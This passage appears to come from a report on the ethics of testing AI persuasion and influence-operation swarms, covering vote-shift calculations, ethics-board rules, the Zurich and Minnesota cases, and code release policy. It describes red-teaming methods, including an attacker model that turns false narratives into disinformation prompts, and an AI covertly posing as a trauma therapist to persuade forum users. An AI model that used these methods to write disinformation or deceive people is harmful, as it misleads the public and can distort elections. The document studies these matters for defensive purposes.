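This was not an experiment, and it covered one platform and an operation run by people. The researchers could not measure effects on other platforms, the influence of hacked documents or the damage done by the public reaction to the operation. The result is therefore weak evidence of the most an AI swarm could achieve. It does show that audience size can be a very misleading measure of influence, since an estimated 32 million American users may have been exposed to the Russian posts.

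Researchers can make a test with volunteers more realistic by measuring what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Giving people information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective of eight for getting signatures.

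The comparison used only 15 versions of the conversation in one study and eight in the other, so it could have missed a modest link between opinions and signatures. Even so, defenders who rank tactics by changes in opinion may prepare for the wrong ones. They can learn this from people who agreed to take part, although those people were paid for their attention.

### What an unsuspecting public adds

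The immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference in persuasion between participants whose chatbot claimed to be human and those whose chatbot said it was an AI. The difference was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033. Supporters of covert tests argue that people behave differently when they don't know that someone is trying to persuade them, and this result makes one part of that argument look weak. However, all the participants knew that they were in a study.

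Velez's participants had an experience closer to ordinary life, although they had agreed that they might be exposed to persuasive information. Users in the hidden group were slightly more likely than others to say that the platform felt biased and was trying to persuade them.

Only a social network can show how a message spreads from one user to another. Eady and colleagues found that most people who saw posts from Russian accounts did not follow those accounts. They saw the posts mainly because ordinary users they followed had retweeted them, and by election day retweets accounted for 75% to 80% of exposure. A private chatbot cannot reproduce this spread, and a mock platform can do so only roughly, because its users have no history together.

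However, the researchers discovered this without posting any propaganda. Studying a real operation is as realistic as a covert test and adds no new deception. But nobody assigned the posts at random, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of the posts from the views of the people who saw them. They also have to wait for an adversary to try a tactic. A covert field test therefore has a fairly narrow advantage. It can show how a new tactic affects people who are unaware of any study and how the platform's defences respond.

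### How many votes a test moves

Realistic tests are likely to find small effects, which require large samples to detect. For example, researchers might test a message supporting candidate A shortly before a two-candidate election. They would send it to one randomly chosen group, the treated arm, and send nothing to a control arm of equal size. They would then compare the share of each arm that votes for A.

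Support for A is near 50%. The researchers use a 5% test, meaning that they accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when none exists, and they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If the message raises support by $d$, the number of people they need in each arm is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{d^2} \approx \frac{4}{d^2}$$

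The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power, and $0.5 \times 0.5$ is the variance of a yes-or-no choice when support is at 50%. Multiplying $n$ by $d$ gives the number of votes shifted in the treated arm, about $4/d$. Detecting a shift of 3 points ($d = 0.03$) takes about 4,440 people per arm and shifts about 133 votes. Detecting a shift of 1 point takes 40,000 people per arm and shifts 400 votes. Testing a weaker message therefore shifts more votes in total, because researchers have to send it to many more people.

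If each of those voters would otherwise have chosen candidate B, each switch changes the margin by two votes. In a council race decided by 80 votes, 41 switches would reverse the result. A test for a 3-point effect among that council's voters would switch more than three times that many votes. In a national race decided by 500,000 votes, the 400 votes switched by the larger test would change the margin by only 800.

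National totals can hide local effects, so it also matters where the participants live. If the researchers spread 4,440 treated people evenly over 500 constituencies, each would have about nine, and the expected shift would be roughly a quarter of a vote per constituency. If all of them lived in one town, the combined shift could decide a local election.

In a live test, many people never see the message, which changes these figures. If only 60% of the treated arm sees it, as in Velez's hidden group, a 3-point effect on those people averages 1.8 points across the whole arm. The researchers then need about 12,300 people per arm, and the test shifts about 222 votes.

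Researchers can ask volunteers beforehand whom they support, which reduces the number of people a test needs. If that answer has a correlation of 0.9 with their eventual vote, adjusting for it cuts the required sample by 81%. The test for a 3-point effect then needs about 840 people per arm and shifts about 25 votes. Researchers can seldom question an unsuspecting public in advance, so a covert test usually has to shift more votes to be equally precise.

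Slough (2024), in *Making a Difference*, offers a stricter way to decide whether an election experiment is safe. Instead of using the expected effect, she calculates the largest share of votes in a district that the experiment could change:

$$M = S \times \max(a, 1-a)$$

Here $S$ is the share of the district's registered voters whom the experiment treats, and $a$ is the share of them who would have voted for the likely winner anyway. She then takes a cautious forecast of the margin of victory, with only 5% of the possible results closer than that. The experiment should go ahead only if $2M$ is smaller than that margin.

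Suppose the council district has 12,000 registered voters and 4,440 of them are in the treated arm. Then $S$ is 37%, and with $a$ at 50%, $2M$ is also 37%, so the researchers could run the test only if they expected a landslide. Slough's rule is deliberately cautious because it assumes that a message changes every vote it could change, which no message does. She argues that an average effect is the wrong guide, because a small average can conceal larger effects in particular places, and what matters ethically is who wins each seat.

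Her rule becomes stricter when messages spread. If a treatment could reach every voter in a district through other people, no experiment in a contested election would satisfy the rule. This is a serious problem for a covert test of a swarm, since swarms are designed to spread messages.

Political scientists have been slow to make such calculations. The American Political Science Association's guidance treats election studies as posing minimal social risk if they are too small to alter the outcome. But Slough examined 129 registered experiments and found only two whose written design considerations included the possibility of changing an election result.

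### Two arms that push in opposite directions

Researchers can reduce the expected effect on an election by replacing the control arm with one that receives messages for candidate B. If each message moves its audience by $d$, the arms are $2d$ apart. Putting $2d$ into the formula gives $4/(2d)^2$, or $1/d^2$ people per arm. A 3-point effect requires about 1,110 people per arm, and the messages shift about 33 votes towards A in one arm and 33 towards B in the other. A 1-point effect requires 10,000 people per arm and shifts 100 votes each way. The expected net shift is zero, and researchers try to persuade half as many people as they would with a control arm.

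Unequally persuasive messages would upset this balance. If the message for A moved people by 6 points and the message for B had no effect, the gap between the arms would be the same as if each had moved them by 3, but A would gain about 67 votes. Without a control arm, the researchers couldn't tell these cases apart even afterwards.

Chance also leaves some imbalance. If each person has a 3% chance of switching, the number of switches in an arm of 1,110 people will typically be within about six of the expected 33. The net shift would usually stay within 16 votes either way, which could change the margin by up to 32 votes. Few elections are that close, but some local ones are. The researchers should also balance the arms within each district, since a gain for A in one town does not cancel a gain for B in another.

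Having a chatbot argue against each participant's existing view can leave an experiment's arms unbalanced. Velez and colleagues used this design, and because more of their participants supported basic income than opposed it, the chatbot argued against the policy with 903 people and for it with 519. In an election experiment, a similar design would favour whichever candidate was behind.

The harms of deception and lost trust add up across the two arms. In Velez's experiment, hidden persuasion reduced users' willingness to recommend the platform and to keep using it by 0.113 standard deviations each. That is about three times the effect on their opinions, although users did not report trusting the platform less. If people on a public forum react the same way, a test could do more to drive them away from the forum than to change their political views.

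### Fictional races and the timing of a test

Testing with fictional races protects real ones, but party labels are a large part of what makes voters hard to persuade. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns had an average effect of zero in general elections, but did have effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow a party label. A test with invented candidates and no parties would therefore probably exaggerate what a campaign could do in a general election. Giving the candidates real party labels would make the test more realistic.

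Researchers also have to tell participants that the race is fictional. The Loop's *Against misinformation as method in political science* argues that giving people made-up information is deception, and that studies that do it are often invalid as well as unethical. Labelling the race as fictional avoids this deception, but people may answer more casually when nothing depends on their choice.

Testing long before an election leaves time for the effect to fade. Kalla and Broockman found that when campaigns contacted voters months ahead, they often had a persuasive effect if it was measured immediately, but it faded before election day. The same methods usually had no effect, even at first, when campaigns used them close to the vote. An early test is therefore safer for the election, but its result is weak evidence of what would happen in the final weeks. Some effects also fade slowly, and in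 Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, more than half of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks.

Researchers who wait until after polling day avoid this uncertainty, but they lose the rival advertising, news coverage and pressure of an approaching decision, all of which might weaken or strengthen a message. They can still learn how agents coordinate, which accounts a platform removes and whether readers recognise a false claim. For these purposes, a delay of several months does little harm unless the tactic is already in use or another vote is close.

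The elections in which persuasion works best are often the ones in which a test could do the most damage. Local races and primaries may have few voters, weak party cues and unpredictable results. Slough notes that interest in low-information and low-turnout contests has led researchers to study local and legislative elections, where an experiment of a given size is more likely to change the outcome.

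### Findings that would move each side

Supporters of testing only on simulated populations could make their case much stronger by publishing a simulation's ranking of several new tactics before another team tests the same tactics on volunteers in everyday use. If the rankings agreed across several topics, it would be hard to justify exposing more people to the same kind of test. If the simulation repeatedly did no better than assuming no effect, as happened in the vaccination trials, its supporters should stop using it to rank persuasive tactics. The evidence so far points more towards the second outcome, though it does not count against simulations of how agents coordinate.

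People who insist on consent should be less confident in their method if volunteers react differently from everyone else even after months of ordinary use. Researchers could check this without running a covert campaign by waiting until a platform exposes a real operation, then comparing how members of a consenting research panel and other users had responded to the same posts. A large and consistent difference would show that studies with volunteers miss something important, while a small one would remove much of the scientific reason for covert tests.

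Supporters of covert tests would have most trouble answering a finding that realistic effects are as small as Velez's. Detecting a 1-point shift takes about 40,000 people per arm, while the Zurich researchers had roughly 160 posts in each group. At the success rates they observed, groups of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. A covert test that small may do little harm to an election, but it is unlikely to detect the effect of a typical influence operation. Supporters would have a better case if they could name a tactic with a large expected effect, show that a study of volunteers could not reveal that effect, and test the tactic where no vote was near.

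## Who should approve a test

Researchers who have spent months preparing a test usually want to run it, which is a good reason not to let them decide alone whether it is safe. Universities leave that decision to ethics boards. The rules for these boards come largely from medicine, where the person most at risk is the patient. They are fairly easy to apply to a volunteer who talks with a persuasive chatbot, but harder to apply when a test could harm a voter who never took part, or someone a propagandist later targets with a copy of the tool.

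### How an American board decides

In the United States, boards follow the Common Rule, a set of regulations for federally conducted or supported research on people. The government first published the rule in 1991 and significantly revised it in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Many universities also apply it to research without federal funding.

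A board first has to establish whether a study has human subjects. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees the Common Rule, and its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains and uses information through intervention or interaction, or handles identifiable private information. Changing someone's surroundings for research purposes is an intervention, and writing to them is an interaction. A team that posts propaganda on a live platform and studies how each reader responds therefore has human subjects, even if the readers never learn of the study.

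Some studies of this kind are exempt from full review. One exemption covers brief, harmless interventions with adults who agree to them in advance. When researchers mislead participants about the study's purpose, the exemption applies only if the participants agreed beforehand to be misled. Costello and colleagues came close to meeting this condition with a consent form that warned of inaccurate information. Lin and colleagues described a persuasive chatbot as "neutral", which would not meet it unless participants had also agreed to some deception. A board might also doubt that promoting a conspiracy theory is harmless, and the study would then need a full review however candid the form was.

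In a full review, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Researchers normally need informed consent. The board can waive it, or let them withhold part of the truth, if

- the research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
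- they could not practicably use anonymous data instead of any identifiable private information;
- the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
- the subjects will receive further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

Minimal risk means the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. This standard is hard to apply to social media, where users already encounter liars, bots and propaganda. Researchers could argue that one more false post adds nothing unusual, but that reasoning would let them do more to users as a platform gets worse. A board could instead ask what members of the forum being studied have reason to expect. On r/ChangeMyView, members could expect others to follow the forum's rules.

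It has become harder for researchers to show that they need a waiver, since Velez and colleagues managed to hide persuasion from consenting users.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described similar conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She would also require researchers to debrief people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. In her view, the Zurich experiment probably would not have qualified as low-risk research because its AI posed as a trauma therapist. But she admitted that she might not have foreseen this as a reviewer.

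When a test uses agents, the board reviews the plan before anyone has written the messages, so it can't review the messages themselves. It could ask for a sample of the model's output and a list of identities and subjects that the agents may not use. The board would learn more from these than from a promise to check each comment.

American review boards can require changes to a study or reject it, and university officials cannot overrule a rejection. Researchers must get approval before they change an approved plan, unless they have to act at once to protect a subject.

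### Zurich and European practice

The Zurich committee had no such power. In its opinion on the Reddit project, it called the study "exceptionally challenging". The university told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university added that the committee's assessments were recommendations without legal force.

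The researchers did not follow the advice about the rules or about informing participants. It is unclear whether they improved their justification. An American board with the same doubts could have withheld approval until the researchers met each condition, and they would have had to return to the board before switching to personalised arguments. But even a board with binding powers might have waived consent if it had agreed with the university, which later called the risks minimal.

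The committee's weakness reflects the scope of Swiss law. The Human Research Act requires approval from a cantonal ethics committee for studies of human diseases and of the structure and function of the human body. A study of political persuasion normally falls outside the Act, so the university decides how to review it.

The European Union has no single law on ethics review for social science, and its members' rules differ widely. Sweden's Ethical Review Act requires researchers to get permission from a national authority if they use sensitive personal data, including political opinions, or aim to influence people physically or psychologically. Those who start without it can face criminal charges. An experiment like Zurich's would almost certainly have needed approval there. In Austria, by contrast, guidelines for communication researchers at the University of Vienna recommend sending proposals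 to the ethics committee for certain studies, such as those that take blood, show severely disturbing material or involve people who cannot give consent.

Applicants for EU research grants also complete an ethics self-assessment, which the European Commission can follow with a review by independent experts. The Commission's guidance includes questions about possible misuse of the results. This process comes closer to covering downstream harm than the American rule does, but it applies only to projects submitted for EU funding.

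### When nobody counts as a subject

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual, so a team that runs a campaign like IO Factory's on invented accounts has no human subjects and usually no reason to contact a review board. Using real people's public posts makes little difference. The rule defines private information partly by whether people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, and that is hard to claim for a public tweet. Research that only reuses identifiable private information is also exempt if the information is publicly available. The USC team's 40 profiles of Twitter users would probably have passed on either ground.

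A test might still count as human subjects research, because the definition of a human subject also covers people about whom researchers "generate" identifiable private information. A model arguably generates such information when it infers a named user's politics or health from harmless posts. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators already question the current definition of identifiability, since AI makes it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous data.

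The University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits" study shows that researchers can deceive people without recognizing them as human subjects. Maintainers, some of them volunteers, review every change that outsiders propose to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether someone could get security flaws past these reviewers. They sent five patches from two fake accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. They said they meant to alert the maintainers before any flawed code entered the kernel.

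The University of Minnesota researchers did not ask for ethics review beforehand because they believed they were studying the patching process and not the people who ran it. After other researchers complained, the university's board examined the project and agreed that it was not human research. One of the complainants, posting as rmayr (2021) in *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, replied that wasting people's time without their consent is also a harm, and argued that academics cannot decide by themselves whether their experiments on people are ethical.

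Much of the disagreement is over the word "about". The researchers interacted with maintainers, but they could say that the information they gathered was about a review system. That argument is weak, because the system consisted of people making judgements and the experiment worked by deceiving them. But a team testing how well a platform catches fake accounts could make the same argument, saying that it was studying the platform's security and that the users who read its posts were incidental.

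The dispute became public in April 2021, after the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, had accepted the paper. Patches from a separate Minnesota project had angered Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* recounts how the university lost its right to contribute. The ban also affected uninvolved students and staff. Kernel developers then rechecked more than 400 earlier patches from Minnesota and found most of them sound. The researchers withdrew the paper and, in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), apologised for the extra work that their "inappropriately designed" project had caused.

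### Harm outside a board's remit

The Common Rule also limits what a board may weigh when a study does have human subjects. Section 46.111(a)(2) says the IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained", and the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives possible effects on public policy as an example. If researchers find that replying to busy discussions is the best way to spread propaganda, and a propagandist then does so, the damage comes from applying the knowledge, so a board that follows the text would not consider it.

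This restriction rightly prevents a board from rejecting a study of welfare or policing because its members dislike the policies that the results might support. But in a test of an influence operation, the greatest danger is often that an adversary could use the results, and the restriction also prevents the board from considering that.

The exclusion might not cover the release of working attack code. A board could treat that release as part of the research itself, since copying a program is different from applying a finding. But the approval criteria refer to risks to subjects, and the people whom a stranger later targets with the code are not subjects. Nor are most of the voters in an election that a test disturbs, although that harm would be immediate and would not depend on anyone applying the results.

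Political scientists from Stanford and Dartmouth disturbed an election in this way in October 2014, when they sent mailers to about 100,000 Montana voters before two state supreme court races. The races were officially nonpartisan, and the researchers were testing whether information about the candidates' ideology would affect participation. Each mailer placed the candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, with Barack Obama and Mitt Romney as reference points. It was titled "2014 Montana General Election Voter Information Guide" and carried the state seal, so it looked official.

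Dartmouth's ethics board had reviewed the project, but the Stanford researchers had not submitted it to their own university's board. After complaints from Montana officials, the presidents of both universities sent the recipients an apology. In 2015, the state's Commissioner of Political Practices found that the project had broken campaign law because nobody had registered it or reported the spending.

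Receiving a postcard poses very little risk, so a review focused on each recipient would find little wrong. The problem was that the postcards went to roughly 15% of Montana's registered voters. If half of those recipients would have backed the likely winner anyway, Slough's rule would have allowed the experiment only if the researchers could confidently expect a margin above 15 percentage points. The sitting justices won both races, but the researchers could not have counted on that when they sent the postcards.

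### Rules written to fill the gaps

Computer security researchers were among the first to look beyond human subjects. The US Department of Homeland Security published their Menlo Report in 2012. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, on which the Common Rule is based: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice. It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. Researchers following the report should also identify everyone a project could affect, including people they never interact with. For a simulated influence campaign, the list would include real people or organisations that appear in the messages, platforms where a copy of the tool might be used and the users it might reach. The report is guidance that researchers must follow only if a funder, university or conference requires it.

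The American Political Science Association addressed elections more directly in its 2020 principles for research with human subjects. Under these principles, political scientists should consider the wider social effects of studying a political process, and generally should not compromise its integrity without the consent of the people directly engaged by the research. In Montana, this would have required asking the recipients for consent or making the experiment too small to affect the election. The recipients' consent would still not have covered the state's other voters. The association also has few means of enforcing its principles, particularly against computer scientists, who build many of the simulations and do not belong to it.

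Conferences can refuse to publish a paper, which gives them more power over researchers who need publications. The committee that had accepted the Minnesota paper announced changes to how it handles ethics (IEEE S&P, 2021). Since 2022, the conference has had a research ethics committee and has encouraged authors to consult the Menlo Report. In 2025, USENIX Security, another leading conference, began requiring authors to discuss ethics in their papers. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) attributes the growing interest in ethics to controversies such as Minnesota's and the earlier Encore study, which measured internet censorship in a way that raised fears for users in repressive countries.

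Conference review comes too late to protect anyone from the experiment. *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, from the language technology conference NAACL, says that a programme committee is not the best group to judge whether finished work meets ethical standards, and calls for ethics review while researchers are still designing the study. Reviewers who find a problem in finished work must either reject useful results or appear to reward the conduct that produced them. The USENIX Security committee faced this choice in 2023, when it accepted a paper despite "significant ethical concerns" and published a statement about them alongside it. Researchers can also avoid conference review by posting their work online, as the Zurich team did with its abstract.

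Stanford tried intervening earlier, at the funding stage. Its Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, required researchers seeking grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines read these statements and could ask for changes, and the institute withheld the money until the process was complete. The review does not require a project to have human subjects, so it could cover a simulation. The panel is also meant to consider the long-range effects that the Common Rule excludes.

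Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) reported on the first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals. In a survey of the researchers, 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging for a new requirement, but they measure what researchers thought of the process, not whether it prevented harm. Researchers who may need another grant from the same institute also have a reason to answer favorably. The review also does not cover projects cheap enough to run without a grant, such as a simulation of 50 agents on an open model, which anyone with a suitable computer can run.

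### Companies, think tanks and independent researchers

Tests run outside universities may get no review. The Common Rule applies to a private organisation's research if a federal agency supports it, but generally not if the organisation funds it with its own money. The rule also excludes authorised operational activities in support of intelligence, homeland security or defence, so an agency that red-teams an influence operation as part of a mission may not need a review board's approval either.

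Research partnerships between companies and universities can go without ethics review from either institution. Cornell University researchers co-wrote the paper on Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' moods, but Cornell's board decided that it did not need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell professor had seen only the results. Facebook later set up an internal review process for its research.

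Other companies also have internal committees, including Google DeepMind, which has one for research on human behaviour. An internal committee understands the technology and can act quickly, but its members work for the company whose project they are judging, and outsiders rarely learn what it has rejected. Think tanks and independent researchers can pay a commercial ethics board to review their work. These boards are accustomed to reviewing clinical trials and apply much the same criteria as a university board, with the same gaps. A firm like IntelEye that tests agents on voters has little reason to hire one voluntarily.

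Governments can require more. Maryland applies the federal rules to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it. The EU's AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, and it requires a public authority's approval and, in general, the subjects' informed consent to test them in real-world conditions. Both approaches rely on researchers to disclose their tests, and covert tests are easy to hide. Neither approach covers simulations.

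### Stronger ethics boards

The simplest reform would be to give existing boards more authority and expertise. They already have members, procedures and, in the United States, the power to stop a study. A university could make the boards' decisions binding for all research, require a full review whenever agents will approach people without their knowledge, and have a specialist in elections or platform security advise on such cases. The Common Rule already lets boards invite outside experts, though those experts may not vote.

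American policy is moving towards lighter review. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS said it was considering wider exemptions for some low-risk research and more flexibility over trivial changes to approved plans. Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli science site Hayadan, reported that HHS had acknowledged that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the rules differently. There was no full text of the new exemptions, so their effect on persuasion research was unknown.

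Boards would have more time for harder cases if they reviewed trivial changes more lightly, but it is hard to tell which changes are trivial. The Zurich researchers may have seen the switch from value-based to personalised arguments as a small technical change, yet it led them to profile users by ethnicity and politics.

Even a powerful board would look mainly at participants. Congress or the agencies could change this by rewriting section 46.111(a)(2), but boards would then have to predict the social effects of everything from drug trials to surveys, and few have the knowledge to do so.

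### A second review for harm to society

A separate panel modeled on Stanford's could do that work for a small number of projects, leaving the protection of participants to the ethics board. Before researchers build anything, the panel could require them to calculate the effect on an election, use invented candidates or keep the attack code private. It is the only one of these reforms designed to cover a simulation whose main danger is what others do with it.

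The main difficulty with a review panel is politics. To judge whether a test would harm society, the panel must decide which kinds of influence are harmful, and its members will have opinions about the causes involved. They might approve a simulated campaign against a party they dislike but find grave risks in the same campaign against their own. If the government appoints the panel, officials could block research into influence operations that help them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, argues in *The Trump Administration’s Plan To Politicize Federal Grants Would Harm American Health* (2026) that a proposed rule on federal grants would open research to politically motivated decisions. Conservatives have reason to worry similarly about university panels, since American professors lean heavily to the left.

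An experiment suggests that such bias is a real danger. Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985) sent invented research proposals to 157 university ethics boards, varying both the ethical problems and the political sensitivity of the subject. Boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive proposals, and they often objected to the political impact of the possible findings, even though their rules required them to disregard long-range effects. A panel explicitly told to consider such effects would have even more room for bias.

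A panel can limit the problem by using criteria that do not depend on which cause a message supports. Slough's calculation, for example, gives the same answer whichever candidate the message favors. The researchers could also submit the proposal with party names removed, or a second group could review a version with the sides reversed. If the two groups reached different decisions, the panel would have to explain why. These checks work well for questions about sample size, timing and access to the code, but less well when the content matters, because a false claim about one group may really be more dangerous than a similar claim about another.

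### Consent from the community or platform

Hurst compares an online forum to a school, where researchers ask the administration before they approach the pupils. She thinks the Zurich team should have asked the moderators first, because the moderators had taken on a duty to protect the forum. Ordinary users could still have not known about the test. The Minnesota researchers could likewise have asked a senior kernel developer to secretly authorise the flawed patches and make sure none went further.

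But moderators are not elected by everyone who uses a forum, and they cannot accept a risk of distress on behalf of a rape survivor who happens to read it. Their consent works best as an additional condition. It is also harder to obtain on X or TikTok, where most posts do not belong to a community with moderators. The platform could give permission, but a company has commercial reasons to refuse a test that might expose poor security, or to approve only tests it expects to pass. If platforms had the final say, the public might learn least about the ones with the weakest defences.

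### Less review in advance

Some scholars think researchers already need too much permission. The legal scholar Philip Hamburger argued in *The New Censorship* (2004) that ethics boards amount to a licensing system for speech. The American Association of University Professors has proposed exempting research on competent adults from ethics review if it consists only of surveys, interviews or observation in public places. The case against requiring permission is strongest for simulations, which have no participants to protect. A political consultant can run the same program without asking anyone, and a delay of several months may leave defenders studying outdated tactics. Instead of requiring approval, universities could hold researchers responsible for any harm they cause.

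For covert tests, punishment afterwards is a poor substitute for approval beforehand. It cannot rerun an election or find every stranger who read a false post. It was also uneven in the cases above. The University of Zurich warned its principal investigator, while the ban on the University of Minnesota extended to people who had done nothing wrong. The professors' proposal would not have covered either study, because both teams went beyond observation and deceived people.

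A university could require a notice instead of approval for low-risk simulations. Before the first run, the team would record its purpose, its use of real people's data and its plans for the code. It could then start at once unless it intended to connect the agents to a live platform or release them. This would delay most projects by an afternoon instead of a term, and a reviewer would have a record to check if the plans changed.

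## Whether to publish agent code, prompts and results

A review panel can make a team promise to keep its attack code private, but the team usually decides alone what to do with the experiment's prompts, personas, logs and findings. Withholding a file by mistake is easier to correct than releasing one by mistake, because the team can publish the file later but cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

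### Three positions

Some researchers would publish everything. Orlando and colleagues, who simulated a campaign with 50 agents, argue that openly documenting how agents coordinate contributes to transparency and evidence-based defences. Publication also lets other scientists run the same agents, which they must do to fully check a finding about them. Defenders need realistic material to practise on. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text aimed at AI programming assistants, includes live attacks in its public data because developers could not otherwise test their systems against real ones. Those attacks were already public, but a team that builds a new campaign tool may create something adversaries lack.

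Others would withhold anything an adversary could run. The best argument for this is in Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). When someone publishes a software flaw, the maker can often send every user a fix within weeks. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are much harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody wants them to stop. A swarm exploits the similar habit of treating many people's agreement as evidence, and anyone who gave up that habit would also ignore real majorities. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

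A third group would release a study in tiers. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), another security study, sets out such a plan file by file. Everyone gets the benchmark, the testing program and excerpts from the prompts. Only verified researchers get the working prompts, the stored attack strategies and the collections of attacks. Nobody gets credentials or records of real users. Tiers are attractive because scientists can often check a measurement without the file an attacker wants most.

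Influence research has a precedent for sharing code with selected partners. FFI, Norway's defence research institute, offers the source code of Somulator, its simulator of the online information environment, to NATO and allied partners on request. According to an FFI fact sheet, the offer also covers relevant research partners.

### GPT-2's staged release

Much of this argument dates from 2019 and concerns GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible news stories. OpenAI announced it in February but held back the full version, fearing that people would mass-produce fake articles, reviews and comments. It first released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), followed by versions with 355 million and 774 million. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could still change its plans. It released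 the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. The gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew, according to its account of the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

The partners' findings, which OpenAI summarised in November, were mixed. In a Cornell survey, people gave text from the three larger versions of GPT-2 credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of model size. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology.

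OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, and one post in a hundred came from a model, then in every 10,000 posts it would flag 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and 495 human ones.

Other researchers thought the delay was pointless. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published its code, though for some months researchers had to request the larger versions by email. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous. When his team released a similar model, he accepted that there were dangers but argued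 that they called for more openness. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence also released Grover in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that OpenAI was creating a historical example that the field needed.

It is hard to tell whether delaying GPT-2's full release prevented misuse. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, but GPT-2 may have written too badly to be worth misusing, or its misusers may have stayed hidden. OpenAI expected more misuse once models became more reliable and coherent.

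Later releases showed how briefly a developer can hold a model back. OpenAI at first offered GPT-3, its next model, only through a tightly restricted online service. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) reports that OpenAI then loosened the restrictions and that others released models that were only slightly less capable, with no restrictions. In 2022 Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the model itself, but somebody leaked the model after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). By 2026, the Iranian and Chinese campaigns described in the New York Times investigation were using open models.

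Staging a release therefore gives people time to prepare defenses, but this helps little unless somebody uses it. For example, several months before releasing the code for a new influence tool, a team could give platforms the traces its agents leave.

### What research teams release now

Orlando and colleagues released their code and a dashboard, and published their agents' prompts in an appendix. The dashboard replays the evolution of the simulated network, and users can switch between levels of coordination and watch the campaign's hashtag spread. Publishing the prompts has already been useful because readers can use them to question whether the operators' teamwork was as spontaneous as it looks.

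Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Anecdoctoring*, went further and added their code to PyRIT, an open toolkit for red-teaming AI. The team, which included Microsoft researchers, tested how readily models would write disinformation suited to a particular place. They collected 9,815 fact-checking articles in English, Spanish and Hindi and grouped the false claims into 501 recurring narratives. A model then mapped the people, places and events in each narrative, and an attacking model turned the map into instructions for a false tweet. Several of the models tested complied more than 80% of the time in every language and location.

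Cuevas and colleagues shared the code so that other researchers could adapt the method to new places. A propagandist could adapt it too, but would gain less than the success rates suggest. The method tests whether a model will write disinformation or refuse, and a propagandist can often avoid refusals by choosing a permissive open model.

Security researchers studying other kinds of attack have sometimes been more cautious. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) describes an automated attacker, but its team restricted access to the parts most open to misuse, including the full set of successful attack prompts.

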